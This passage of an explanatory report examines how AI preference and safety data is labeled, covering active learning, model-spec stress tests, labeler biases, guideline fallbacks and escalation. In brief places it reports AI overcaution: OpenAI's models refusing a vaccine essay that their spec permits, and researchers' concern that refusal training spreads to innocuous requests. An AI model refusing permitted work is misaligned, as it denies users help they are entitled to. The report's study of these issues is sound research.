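Markov and colleagues ran three selection methods in parallel on OpenAI's traffic. One picked prompts at random, one picked from prompts that the current classifier scored above a threshold, and one picked prompts with scores closest to 0.5, where the classifier's predictions were least certain. The two score-based methods, which are forms of active learning, captured up to 22 times as many harmful examples as random selection and improved the classifier's performance on rare categories by up to 10 times. The examples were training data for a safety classifier,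 not preference data, but the method should work on any large stream of prompts. Projects can also use this kind of score to decide which items an AI labeler should pass to a person.

The weak point of active learning is its starting examples. A classifier needs some before it can choose anything, and people usually find them with a keyword search, which favors one part of the category. In *Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack*, Silcock and Löwe (2026) measured the effect on detecting hate speech against religious groups, which made up 1.34% of a collection of social media comments. The classifier started with 100 labeled comments, including 50 examples of hate speech, all attacking Muslims. Over ten rounds, each active learning method chose another 1,000 comments for labeling. Silcock and Löwe then measured how much of the hate speech against other religions the classifier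 recognized, averaged over 25 runs.

Picking the comments the classifier was least sure about gave a result of 2%, while random picking did better, at 17%. A classifier trained on one kind of hate speech confidently marks the other kinds as harmless, so the first method rarely selects them for labeling.

The best method reached 55%. It trained a second model to tell labeled comments from unlabeled ones, then chose the comments that looked least like the labeled ones. Another method also looked for unfamiliar comments but did no better than random picking, and the experiments don't show why. Even the best classifiers were wrong about more than four in five of the comments they flagged.

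The bias doesn't always persist. When Silcock and Löwe repeated the test with news articles, every active method recovered 86–91% of the topic missing from the starting set. But edge cases seem likely to behave more like the hate speech, because they are loosely defined and a project often starts from the few that somebody happened to notice. OpenAI's random stream gives some protection, but at a rate of 1 in 10,000 it contributes very few examples.

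### Cases that people and models invent

A project can also have people write difficult cases instead of waiting to find them. Markov and colleagues found that early versions of their classifier marked the phrase "black women" as hateful. They wrote sentence templates that call a subject selfish or foolish, then filled in the subject with either a demographic group or an object such as a black blanket, so that nearly identical sentences had opposite labels. Adding 69,000 of these examples raised the classifier's average score on hateful content from 0.417 to 0.551, on a measure where 1 is perfect.

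Projects can also select difficult prompts. In 2026, Sencar and colleagues kept only prompts that at least one model got wrong.

Language models can write rare cases in bulk. OpenAI had almost no self-harm examples to start from, so Markov and colleagues gave GPT-3 detailed instructions for writing them. One set of instructions was for a forum post by a teenager about a friend who cut herself last week, which had to include the word "camera" and avoid the phrase "self-harm". The team then labeled the results. When they instead assumed that each example matched its instructions, and generated twice as many examples as they had real ones, the classifier got worse.

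*Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer dataset, AIRiskDilemmas (2025), which began with 1,040 two-option questions, such as whether a model would lie to save a sick child. Claude 3.5 Sonnet expanded each question into ten detailed dilemmas. A project that keeps a file of precedents can generate variants of them in much the same way.

### Stress-testing a model spec

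In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated hard cases on a much larger scale to look for faults in model specs, the documents in which companies set out how their models should behave. Specs can have the same kinds of gaps as labeling guidelines, and AI labelers may judge answers against them directly.

The team began with 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, such as diplomatic cooperation and national sovereignty, and drew 150,000 random pairs. For each pair, Claude 4 Opus, Claude 3.7 Sonnet or o3 wrote a user request that forces a trade-off between the two values. Many of these requests were too mild to be difficult, so the models also wrote versions in which the user clearly leans toward one value. In one scenario, a user has a board meeting in 30 minutes and wants a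 paragraph promising, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will definitely halve IT costs. After removing refusals and unfinished attempts, the team had more than 410,000 scenarios and analyzed a varied subset of about 300,000.

Twelve models answered each one: five from Anthropic, five from OpenAI, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. To score the answers, Claude 4 Opus first wrote a scale for each scenario, describing answers that range from strongly opposing a value (0) to strongly favoring it (6). An automated step then matched each real answer to a point on the scale. The disagreement score is the larger of two standard deviations:

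D = max(SD of scores on value 1, SD of scores on value 2)

Suppose all twelve models score 5 on the first value, but on the second value six score 2 and the other six score 5. The standard deviations are 0 and 1.5, so D is 1.5, the team's threshold for high disagreement. More than 70,000 scenarios showed substantial disagreement across most of the models.

Zhang and colleagues next tested whether disagreement points to faults in a spec. They used OpenAI's spec, the only detailed one that was public, and OpenAI's five models. Three judge models (Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) read the spec and marked each answer compliant, non-compliant or ambiguous. An answer failed unless a majority marked it compliant. When all five models failed, which the team calls frequent non-compliance, they suspected the spec, because five varied answers should normally include at least one that a sound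 spec allows.

| 1,000 scenarios drawn from | All five pass | At least one fails | All five fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scenarios | 76.1% | 23.9% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all twelve models | 39.3% | 60.7% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among OpenAI's models | 17.9% | 82.1% | 5.1% |

The paper reports that high disagreement raises the rate of frequent non-compliance by 5 to 13 times. The lower figure comes from the 5.1% in the bottom row, which is 4.6 times the rate among all scenarios. The higher figure compares scenarios with low disagreement among OpenAI's models, which had a rate of 0.7%, to those with high disagreement, which had a rate of 9.7%.

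Like the filter in the earlier example, disagreement therefore makes faults much easier to find, but most of what it flags isn't a fault by this test. Even in the 9.7% group, at least one answer passed in about nine scenarios out of ten.

The judges also often disagreed. Across 5,000 answers, Claude 4 Sonnet failed 48.1%, while o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each failed about 36%. Any two judges agreed on 68–77% of answers, and Fleiss' kappa for all three was 0.42, which is moderate. The 9.7% rises to 49.4% if one judge's objection is enough to fail an answer. Another problem is that o3 judged its own answers along with those of the other four models.

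Zhang and colleagues checked examples of these disputes and blamed most of them on the spec's wording, not on carelessness. In one, a parent asks for a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model provides it. One judge, o3, found no false statements in the answer. Another, Claude 4 Sonnet, marked it as breaking the factual accuracy rule because it left out two well-established theories. In this report's terms, this is a borderline case because it's unclear whether the accuracy rule covers omissions.

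### What disagreement among models can and cannot reveal

Disagreement is a good way to find cases where principles conflict. Zhang and colleagues found repeated conflicts between the spec's instruction to assume good intentions and its safety rules. If a request could come from either a researcher or someone dangerous, the model breaks one of these principles whether it answers or refuses.

It can also reveal a case that the spec only partly covers. When a user asked how to build tools for self-defense, all of OpenAI's models refused to explain how to make firearms, and all passed. But some also suggested other ways to stay safe, while others only refused. The spec doesn't settle which answer is better, and a labeler comparing them would need to know.

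In a scenario much like the grandmother conversation, a grieving user asks for a letter in the voice of their late father. Three Claude models declined to write as him, unlike the other models. A company that saw this result would have good reason to decide which response it wants.

However, models can agree and still all be wrong. All five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, although the spec tells them to present views from across the spectrum of opinion. Models from one company share much of their training, so they can all learn the same mistake, which then produces no disagreement.

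Models can also disagree for reasons other than the guideline. Models from different companies follow different specs, which is presumably why disagreement among all twelve models predicted non-compliance less well than disagreement among OpenAI's five. A smaller model may also make more mistakes.

Forcing a choice can exaggerate how firm a model's position is. Mahajan and colleagues let 24 models answer "depends" or "equal preference" when comparing two values in the abstract, and the models did so 48% to 100% of the time. This concern applies only partly to the stress test, because the models wrote free answers and the scale had a midpoint.

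The stress test also can't show how often users send such requests, because it started from random pairs of values. Its coverage of the most dangerous topics is limited too, since safety measures blocked many attempts to generate scenarios about biological and chemical weapons.

### Why labelers miss rare targets

A labeler who is shown a rare case still has to recognize it. People looking for a target tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* (Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe, 2025) cites experiments that found this effect among radiologists, airport screeners and people matching fingerprints.

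In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) studied the effect in data labeling. The task was to decide whether a white blood cell is a blast, an abnormal cell that can indicate leukemia. The team reanalyzed earlier data from students, who missed 51.1% of the blasts when only 10% of images showed one.

A majority vote of seven students made this worse. Voting helps only when each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, as the nine grief counselors were. If seven independent labelers each spot only 40% of the targets, the majority spots 29%.

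The team then ran a field experiment with 290 people on DiagnosUs, a platform where users compete for prizes by labeling medical images. A third of the images had gold labels, and users received feedback on those. The platform wanted labels for the rest, 20% of which showed blasts. For some users, 20% of the gold-label images also showed blasts, while for others half did. Showing blasts in half of the gold-label images reduced misses on the other images but increased false alarms.

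Some users gave a probability instead of a yes or no, which let Epping and colleagues correct the results afterward. The pooled probabilities were often too low. In one example, among images that the crowd rated 29–43% likely to be blasts, about three quarters really were. The team used the gold labels to fit two numbers, α and β, that turn a stated probability p into a corrected one, f:

ln(f / (1 − f)) = α ln(p / (1 − p)) + β

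With α = 1 and β = 1, for example, a pooled estimate of 40% becomes 64%, so the label changes from no to yes. Correcting only each person's own estimates raised individual misses to around 60%. Also correcting the pooled estimate cut the crowd's misses to about 9%, from 28% under ordinary yes-or-no voting, with about 3% false alarms. These figures all come from users for whom 20% of the gold-label images showed blasts.

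A project can easily overlook such misses, because plain percentage agreement is high whenever one label is rare. Markov and colleagues therefore audited selected items rather than a random sample: for each category, ten that labelers had marked harmful and ten that the classifier had scored as probably harmful.

### Why categories can widen when clear examples become scarce

Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, found a seemingly opposite effect. They showed students 1,000 dots, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each was blue. Some students saw the share of dots from the blue half of the range fall from 50% to 6%, and they began to call dots blue that they had earlier called not blue.

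The effect persisted when the researchers warned students that blue dots would become rarer, told them to be consistent, or offered $10 to the five most consistent. When blue dots became more common instead, students called fewer of the in-between dots blue.

The last of the seven studies most closely resembles text labeling. Participants played members of an ethics board and judged 240 written research proposals. As clearly unethical proposals became rare, participants rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

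Feedback seems to determine which effect appears. Lyu and colleagues had 25 novices and 21 medical professionals classify blood cells while the share of blasts fell from 50% to 20%. With feedback after every answer, both groups became more reluctant to say "blast", though the professionals shifted less. Without feedback, neither group changed significantly. The study reproduced the low-prevalence effect but not the widening, probably because most of the errors that feedback reveals when targets are rare are false alarms, so people learn to say yes less often. Knowing that targets are rare can also make people say yes less often, even without feedback.

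Lyu and colleagues reviewed earlier experiments and found that widening is the weaker and less consistent of the two effects. It appears most reliably when people get no feedback, don't know the true rate, and judge something without a clear standard, such as whether a proposal is unethical.

*How one block of trials influences the next*, a large online study of skin lesions, found a similar pattern and also found that people were more reluctant to say yes after a batch with rare targets and feedback. *When experience does not promote expertise*, a study of security professionals who check IDs, concludes that feedback doesn't eliminate the low-prevalence effect. This is consistent with the DiagnosUs experiment, where the feedback that reduced misses came from an artificially balanced set of images.

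If these results carry over to chatbot answers, a labeler whose gold-label items are nearly all harmless may start to overlook the few harmful answers. A labeler who gets no feedback and applies a vague rule may instead start to flag answers she used to accept. For example, as the invented company's chatbot stops giving obvious medical advice, she may begin to reject the answer that names an amount of coffee, although the guideline hasn't changed. Active learning could also shift her judgments, because it changes the share of harmful items from one batch to the next.

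No published study seems to have tested either effect on people who label data for language models, and Epping and colleagues caution that the effect may differ in other fields, such as content moderation. Both effects are more plausible for yes-or-no questions, such as whether an answer gives harmful advice, than for comparisons, where neither answer is a rare target. A project could test this fairly easily by putting the same borderline answers into batches with many or few clearly harmful ones, with and without feedback, and checking whether the labels change.

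## What do labelers do when the guideline gives no answer?

A labeler who recognizes an edge case usually still has to label it. She can sometimes skip the item or ask for help. Published guidelines also contain fallbacks, which are broader rules or questions for items that the main rules don't settle.

### OpenAI's fallbacks

Ouyang and colleagues published much of the guideline that labelers followed when they evaluated InstructGPT. When the goals of being helpful, truthful and harmless favored different answers, labelers had six fallbacks:

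1. For most tasks, prefer the more truthful and harmless answer to the more helpful one.
2. Make an exception if one answer is much more helpful, is only slightly less truthful or harmless, and the task isn't in a "high stakes domain" such as therapy, loan applications, or medical or legal advice.
3. If the answers are about equally helpful but untruthful or harmful in different ways, ask which is more likely to harm an end user, and rank it lower.
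4. If the task doesn't make that clear, mark a tie.
5. In borderline cases, ask which answer you would rather receive from a customer assistant who is trying to help you with the task.
6. Use your best judgment.

Consider the runner who asks how much coffee to drink, where one answer names an amount and the other declines.

The default favors declining, since a response that gives no advice can't give bad advice. The exception could reverse that. Naming an amount is clearly much more helpful than declining, but whether it is only slightly less harmless depends on how likely the labeler thinks the runner is to have a heart condition. The labeler also has to decide whether the domain is high-stakes, which depends on whether this counts as medical advice, the same doubt that made the case borderline.

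The harm question and the tie apply only when the answers are about equally helpful, so they don't help here. A labeler who is still unsure then imagines which answer she would rather get from a customer assistant. Most healthy people would presumably prefer a number to a refusal, but someone who has had a bad reaction to caffeine might not. After that, she has only her best judgment, so two labelers can follow every step correctly and submit opposite labels.

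Part of the trouble with the fallbacks is that the harm question is about the end user, while the customer assistant test is about the labeler herself.

In the grandmother conversation, a labeler who finds the two answers equally helpful next has to ask whether staying in character throughout is more likely to harm a grieving user than suggesting a call to a friend. If she can't tell, she marks a tie. OpenAI dropped ties when it trained the reward model, so a tie on a pair like this would have had no effect on it.

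For its training data, OpenAI used a different order of priorities, with helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness. Under that order the coffee pair is easy to label, because labelers would choose the answer that gives an amount. The same pair could correctly receive one label in training and the opposite label in evaluation. Ouyang and colleagues were still exploring how to train a model to refuse some requests, and they worried that it would start refusing innocuous ones.

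### Fallbacks in later guidelines

In NVIDIA's 2025 guideline for HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues set a stricter order, telling labelers to compare overall helpfulness first, then correctness, then clarity. Labelers consider length and complexity only when the answers are tied on everything else. They then prefer the shorter answer, or use their own judgment if the lengths are equal.

This settles more cases than OpenAI's list, but sometimes by length alone. In the grandmother conversation, a labeler who sees no other difference between the answers has to prefer the one that doesn't suggest calling a friend, because it is shorter.

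NVIDIA's labelers flag requests for medical advice instead of rating the answers, so they might never compare the two answers to the coffee question. They still have to decide whether the runner is asking for medical advice, but that decision now determines whether the pair gets a label rather than which answer wins.

The guideline also gives labelers some discretion over how strongly to prefer an answer. If one answer scores one point higher on helpfulness, a labeler may call it either "slightly better" or "better".

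Other projects give the labeler's own taste more weight. In *AlpacaFarm* (2023), a framework for simulating human feedback, labelers ultimately had to rely on their own judgment and preference. Mercor's *Example RLHF guidelines*, an undated template from a company that supplies labelers, ranks helpfulness first, accuracy second and harmlessness third, nearly the reverse of OpenAI's order for evaluation. Labelers using the template must also explain in writing any trade-off they made, which leaves a record of how they handled the conflict.

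Coyne mentions that DeepMind took a different approach in a 2022 project, in which labelers looked for violations of specific rules, such as "Do not offer financial advice". Labelers who judge each rule separately don't have to weigh rules against each other, but they can still be unsure whether a rule applies.

### How labelers work out an answer

Psychologists often study reasoning by asking people to think aloud as they work. No published study seems to have done this with people who compare chatbot answers. The available interview studies cover working conditions or other kinds of labeling. Any account of how labelers reason therefore combines some documented steps with a good deal of inference.

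The best-documented step is working out what the user wanted. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reports that OpenAI hires hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and to rate and critique the replies. According to International Business Times Australia's *Inside Project Lily*, which summarizes Cox's investigation, the contractors summarize what the user was trying to do and rate several versions of the reply from 1 to 7. For an edge case, that summary may largely determine the label. Naming an amount looks fine if the labeler writes that the runner wants a casual tip, but it looks more like medical advice if she writes that the runner wants to know what is safe.

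When the guideline gives no answer, labelers probably look for the nearest rule, but the evidence is indirect. Wang and colleagues searched their labelers' written explanations for keywords. About half contained a word related to correctness, about half contained one related to clarity, and 31% contained one related to length. The length figure rose to 38% on coding tasks, where the guideline asked labelers to check whether the code had enough comments. This suggests that labelers pay attention to what the guideline emphasizes. The explanations don't show how labelers reached their decisions, since people can choose first and find a reason afterward, and NVIDIA also prescribed the wording of the opening sentence.

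Studies of image labeling have documented labelers guessing what the client wants. *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (2020) observed two labeling companies, where labelers and managers generally assumed that clients knew exactly how the images should be labeled. *Whose AI Dream?* (2022) found that labelers rarely questioned the power managers and clients had over how labelers understood the data. Preference labelers have a similar reason to guess when a company hires them partly for agreeing with its researchers, as OpenAI did.

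Many projects expect labelers to look facts up. *Trust or Escalate* (2024), a study of AI labelers, warned its labelers that they would often need outside tools to check claims, required them to state how confident they were, and encouraged them to attempt an item before skipping it. How often labelers check facts is unknown. Looking facts up helps with only some edge cases. A labeler can look up how much caffeine is safe for a healthy adult, but not whether her client counts that figure as medical advice.

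Finally, labelers probably go by what they remember reviewers accepting or rejecting. In The Spinoff's *I spent 18 months training generative AI* (2025), a former labeler describes a project where someone reviewed every task and a team leader explained the instructions in calls and messages. The labeler doesn't say whether this feedback settled edge cases.

### What mouse movements reveal

The closest thing to a study of labelers' reasoning is *Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025), which tracked what labelers read. Each of 300 people recruited online judged ten pairs of answers from the helpfulness part of Anthropic's public dataset, so three people judged each of the 1,000 pairs. All the text was blurred, and participants moved the mouse over words to reveal them.

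Participants re-read something in 54% of comparisons. They returned to the answer they eventually chose 38.4% of the time and to the one they rejected 25.4% of the time. Of those who re-read anything, 74% returned to their chosen answer last. de Langis and colleagues interpret this as a final check before submitting. That seems reasonable, although the data would look the same if people tended to favor whichever answer they had read last.

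Participants often skipped the ends of answers, especially answers they rejected. This saves time when an answer is bad from the start, but some edge cases depend on the last line. In the grandmother conversation, the suggestion to call a friend comes at the end, so a labeler who stops early won't notice the difficult choice.

In about 18% of comparisons, participants went back and forth between the two answers. People who did this were more likely to disagree with others about the same pair, whereas people who only re-read something were more likely to agree. Tracking when labelers go back and forth might therefore help a project find edge cases. Reading speed looks less useful, since people who disagreed spent only about 7% longer on each word.

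These participants were not professional labelers. They earned $3 for a short tutorial and ten comparisons, and worked from brief instructions instead of a long guideline. Overall agreement was low, with a Krippendorff's alpha (another statistic that corrects for chance agreement) of 0.25. The study's data also don't show whether participants who hesitated were weighing two rules, trying to remember one, or confused.

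Some labelers may have no preference, however long they think about the question. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) draws on sixty years of research showing that people will answer survey questions on which they have no opinion, or make up a preference on the spot. In the paper's analysis of two datasets, removing the most inconsistent labelers reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. A project's decision about whom to exclude can therefore change many labels. The reversed verdicts weren't necessarily guesses, though, because removing any group of labelers will reverse some close votes.

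### When the rules keep changing

A labeler looking for the nearest rule needs a searchable, stable guideline. Labelers' accounts suggest they often lack one.

Length alone can make a guideline hard to use, because a long one is slow to check for each item. In 2023 the journalist Josh Dzieza reported on a project with 43 pages of rules for labeling clothing in images, though that work is different from labeling data for language models.

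The complaint about Project Lily is more recent and more relevant. According to Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses*, another summary of Cox's investigation, one reviewer said the guidelines kept changing and often contradicted themselves. This is weak evidence because it comes from one anonymous person and the summary gives no examples. OpenAI's replies in these articles are about privacy. The company said it tries to remove personal information before contractors see a conversation, but acknowledged that some can get through.

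Still, the complaint is plausible. The former labeler in The Spinoff's article, who worked for an unnamed company until September 2025, also says that instructions changed constantly and without warning, and that team leaders were often as confused as everyone else. Ouyang and colleagues write that they amended their own instructions when these proved confusing or inconsistent.

One inconsistency remained even in OpenAI's published paper. For a test of toxic language, labelers rated how plausibly a model had continued a sentence. The guideline first describes the scale as 0 to 2, then defines it as 1 to 7. Later it gives 2 as the score for a plausible continuation, although on the 1-to-7 scale a 2 is close to "not at all plausible". A careful labeler would probably work out what OpenAI meant, but another might interpret the scale differently.

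On the other hand, all 19 InstructGPT labelers who responded to a voluntary survey from OpenAI agreed that the instructions were clear. They also appreciated how much the researchers communicated with them, which must be harder to arrange for thousands of contractors than for OpenAI's small team. But labelers can find instructions clear and still interpret them differently, and these labelers disagreed with each other more than a quarter of the time.

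### Why guessing can pay

Working through an edge case takes time, and labelers often have little of it. Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* (2025) surveyed 160 data workers in the United States and interviewed 15. Of the workers who get an estimated time for each task, more than half felt it was often too short to do the task accurately. In the whole sample, 87% said they regularly received tasks they weren't adequately trained for.

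A union and an advocacy group did this research, and both want better conditions for the workers. The respondents did various kinds of data work, including rating search results, so the percentages aren't specific to people who compare chatbot answers.

According to the Spinoff's article, a timer started with each task, and a labeler who ran out of time could lose hours of work without pay. But reviewers gave rushed work bad scores. The company tracked quality and speed, and threatened to remove people whose numbers fell too low. A team leader told the writer that their quality was high but they were too slow, and that they weren't supposed to use all the available time. The writer never found out what the target was. This is one person's account, and the article contains no reply from the company.

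Such conditions affect edge cases more than clear ones, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a company pays $1 per comparison and a clear comparison takes three minutes, so a labeler can earn $20 an hour. An edge case takes ten minutes to think through but only one minute to guess. In the nine minutes she saves by guessing, she could earn $3 on clear comparisons. Because the guideline doesn't settle the case, thinking it through may raise her chance of matching the reviewer who checks her work only from 50% to 60%. The extra time is then worth it only if a mismatch would cost her more than $30.

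On a clear comparison, thinking takes two extra minutes, worth about $0.67, and might raise her chance of a match from 50% to 95%. Thinking is then worthwhile if a mismatch costs her more than about $1.50. A $10 penalty would therefore lead her to take care with clear comparisons but not with edge cases.

Labelers paid by the hour don't lose money by thinking longer about a comparison, but they still have a reason to hurry if the company tracks their speed. Labelers in *HREF* (2024), a benchmark for following instructions, earned $16 an hour and spent an average of about 180 seconds on each comparison, with a standard deviation of 79 seconds. On a similar project, a comparison that took ten minutes would be more than five standard deviations above the average.

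Fear of being removed for not matching the reviewer should make labelers more careful. But it also makes predicting the reviewer's answer their safest strategy, and that answer may differ from what they honestly think. This is fine if the project wants labelers to stand in for its staff, but not if it wants their independent views.

Workers can also lose pay because of faults in the guideline. *CrowdWorkSheets* (2022) reports that clients on some crowdsourcing platforms can reject work and withhold payment, and that unclear instructions and a lack of ways to give feedback often cause these rejections.

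Labelers' experiences vary, though. Nearly 90% of the OpenAI labelers who answered the survey thought their pay was fair, and the Project Lily reviewer reportedly earned more than $50 an hour. Scale AI, one of the two companies that managed NVIDIA's labelers, told NVIDIA's researchers that it offers round-the-clock support, moderated discussion channels and an anonymous hotline. Translated, the other company, said its active labelers earn at least their local minimum wage and can appeal bad ratings.

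### Shortcuts that labelers admit

Some labelers use AI instead of judging the answers themselves. For *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) interviewed three contractors on OpenAI projects, some of which involve more than 10,000 people. Two said that contractors had lost work for using AI. One admitted using it, saying that they "just needed a little boost", and shared what they said was a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work.

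A fourth contractor, who had worked on models for several companies, admitted to either choosing at random or deliberately picking the worst answer. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* quotes the contractor as saying it felt like "getting paid to make AI worse". The contractor described sabotage and indifference, not difficulty with edge cases. Four anonymous sources also can't show how common any of these shortcuts are.

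Mercor, which employed two of the contractors, replied that its contracts prohibit using language models and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used one. International Business Times Australia notes that Cox's article contains no detailed reply from OpenAI.

Enforcing the ban is difficult. According to an internal document that Cox obtained, the contractors who review other people's work may not use AI detectors, because the detectors are unreliable. They must judge the overall pattern instead, and they can't tell a labeler why they suspect AI. Signs of AI use include repetitive wording and finishing very quickly. A labeler may therefore get into trouble for working too fast on one project and too slowly on another.

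Labelers may be tempted to ask a chatbot about an edge case, since it will nearly always produce an answer and a reason for it. If several labelers consult the same chatbot, their labels may agree because of its answer, and the project could wrongly conclude that its guideline covers the case.

A labeler who guesses on every item is easier to catch. *AlpacaFarm* compared each labeler's choices with GPT-4's and found one who agreed with it only about 50% of the time, the rate expected from random guessing. But a labeler who guesses only on edge cases is very hard to detect. Suppose edge cases make up 8% of her items, and guessing lowers her agreement with reviewers on those items from 60% to 50%. Her overall agreement then falls by only 0.8 percentage points, for example from 92% to 91.2%. A project would have to check more than 4,000 of her labels to distinguish that drop from chance. Tests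 made up of easy items wouldn't reveal the guessing at all. The qualification test for *HREF*, for example, required applicants to label at least nine out of ten pairs correctly, but it used pairs in which the better answer was easy to identify.

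## How are hard cases passed up, and who decides them?

A labeler who doesn't want to guess can pass the item to someone with more knowledge or authority. This is called escalation, and the resulting decision is called a ruling. Escalation can take only a click on a skip button, or it can require a meeting of the developer's policy staff.

| Route, cheapest first | Usual trigger | What travels with the item | What tends to get lost |
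|---|---|---|---|
| Skip | The labeler lacks the knowledge or can't make sense of the prompt | Often nothing | The reason, and sometimes the item |
| Flag with a comment | Doubt about a label she has already given | Her label and a note or confidence score | Everything, if nobody reads the note |
| Shared channel | A question other labelers may have too | Her description of the problem | Details she leaves out, and the independence of later labels |
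| Second labeler | Low agreement, or a routine double check | The item, usually without the first label | The first labeler's reasons |
| Team lead | A question the channel didn't settle | Her question and her label | The client's intention, if the lead doesn't know it |
| Subject expert | A factual question | The item and the question | How an ordinary user would see the answer |
| Researchers or policy staff | A gap or conflict in the guideline | A summary of the dispute | Whatever the people in between left out |

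The table is partly inference, because large developers disclose very little about escalation. None seems to have published how many items its labelers escalate, who decides them, how long a decision takes, or how often staff overrule a labeler. Most of the detailed evidence comes from academic projects.

### Skipping, and Google's attempt to limit it

In the best-known dispute about escalation, Google reportedly told contract workers in December 2024 to stop skipping prompts outside their expertise. The workers, employed by the outsourcing firm GlobalLogic, rate answers from Google's Gemini models. TechCrunch reported the story after seeing internal guidance, and Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* summarizes it.

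The old guideline told labelers to skip a task if they lacked "critical expertise (e.g. coding, math)" to rate it. The new one reportedly said, "You should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge." Labelers were to rate the parts they understood and add a note that they didn't know the area. They could skip a task only if a large part of the information was missing, or if the content was harmful and required special consent forms.

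One contractor objected that skipping was supposed to improve accuracy by passing the prompt to someone better. Techzine's *Google’s Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses outside their area* reports a related concern that Gemini might become more likely to give inaccurate information on sensitive topics such as healthcare.

Google replied that labelers also give useful feedback on style, format and other factors. It said their ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms" but, in aggregate, help it measure how well its systems work. A spokesperson added that the new wording wouldn't necessarily affect Gemini's accuracy, because labelers were rating only the parts they understood.

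How well this defense works depends on the rating form. Suppose a labeler with no medical knowledge gets the answer that tells a runner how much coffee to drink. If the form has separate scales for clarity and correctness, she can rate clarity and leave correctness to someone else. If she has to pick one overall winner, she may choose the answer that reads better, and the label itself won't show that she couldn't judge correctness. Her note helps only if someone reads it or gives her rating less weight, and Engadget doesn't report what Google did with the notes.

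It's also unclear whether the old rule worked as the contractor believed. A skipped prompt reaches a better-qualified rater only if the project sends it to one. Otherwise the project gets no feedback on its most specialized prompts, which would be a reasonable motive for restricting skips. If Google's description is accurate, these ratings mainly served to evaluate models, so the case is only indirect evidence about training data.

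### Flags depend on the labeler noticing

Several recent academic projects let labelers record their doubts along with a label. In *PADMÉ* (2026), a dataset for testing AI systems that judge other AI systems, labelers choose the better of two conversations and then mark the choice as a guess, leaning or certain. If they need more information, they can open the policy that the AI in the conversations had to follow.

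*Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026), which studies how sentences express opinions, used two flags. Labelers marked a sentence "Ambiguous" if more than one category applied and it was unclear which to choose, and they also had to mark the categories they were considering. They marked it "Uncertain" if they weren't sure their choice was correct, and had to add a short note. A single confidence score would combine the two problems, which probably call for different responses. An ambiguous item may need a ruling on what the guideline means, while an uncertain labeler may only need someone to point her to the right passage.

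A project can also count how often annotators fail to answer. *Quantifying Ambiguity in Categorical Annotations* (2025) proposes an ambiguity score for each item, based on how evenly its labels split, and includes an explicit "can't solve" option. Staff could use such a score to decide which items to review first.

Labelers can only pass up contentious cases they recognize, and often they don't recognize them. In *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018) asked crowdworkers to classify texts and predict whether other people would agree with them. Fewer than 1% of workers expected most people to disagree. On a fairly factual task, their predictions scored 61% on an accuracy measure where guessing scores 50%. On a sarcasm task, they did no better than chance.

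Workers' predictions of disagreement were right more often than their predictions of agreement, but they missed a larger share of the real disagreements than of the real agreements. A flag is therefore better evidence than the absence of one, but a project that reviews only flagged items will miss many edge cases, including any that a labeler confidently settles in her own way.

### Shared channels

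A labeler with a question can ask the whole group at once. *Aya Model* (Üstün, Aryabumi and colleagues, 2024), which describes an open model that follows instructions in 101 languages, gives the clearest published example. A researcher briefed the labelers in a virtual session, and they could then ask questions in a Slack channel throughout the work. They discussed ambiguous cases and shared recurring error patterns there, and recorded difficult decisions and their reasons in comments on individual ratings. The team writes that this helped labelers judge consistently across languages.

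These labelers were evaluating the finished model, not producing training data. Each task had only three or four labelers, and one person rated each example. When the team had about 100 examples per language rated a second time, the two ratings matched 67.4% of the time on average, with a kappa of 0.38. The channel may have helped, but much disagreement remained, and nobody measured agreement without it.

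Anthropic had a Slack channel too, but apparently for a different purpose. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reports that the researchers first identified the roughly 20 crowdworkers who had produced about 80% of the data. They chose whom to keep working with mainly by how sophisticated and varied the workers' conversations were, then invited those workers to the channel and emailed with them. The stated reasons were to ensure fair pay and to let workers report problems. For example, when workers pointed out that one kind of model responded slowly, Anthropic raised their pay to compensate.

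The paper doesn't mention anyone using the channel to settle hard comparisons, which fits Anthropic's choice to rely on workers' own intuitions. Workers could record doubt by marking how strongly they preferred an answer, but Bai and colleagues dropped every comparison with the weakest available preference instead of having someone rule on it.

Stiennon and colleagues' 2020 summarization work at OpenAI is closer to real escalation. The researchers answered labelers' questions in a shared chat room and gave them regular feedback, to bring the labelers' judgments into line with their own. Bai and colleagues found that Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers only about 63% of the time, a rate they call poor compared with the summarization work and InstructGPT. Less contact between researchers and workers may be part of the reason, though the tasks also differed and Anthropic didn't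 select workers for agreement.

After labelers discuss cases in a channel, their agreement is no longer evidence that the guideline is clear, just as when labelers consult the same chatbot. In *MARCH* (2025), a test set of ambiguous questions, five graduate-level labelers discussed ambiguous cases in calibration sessions and then agreed perfectly on three of the four qualities they judged in the answers. The sessions may have worked very well, or the judgments may have been easy, but we can't tell which from the agreement figures.

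### Adding labelers

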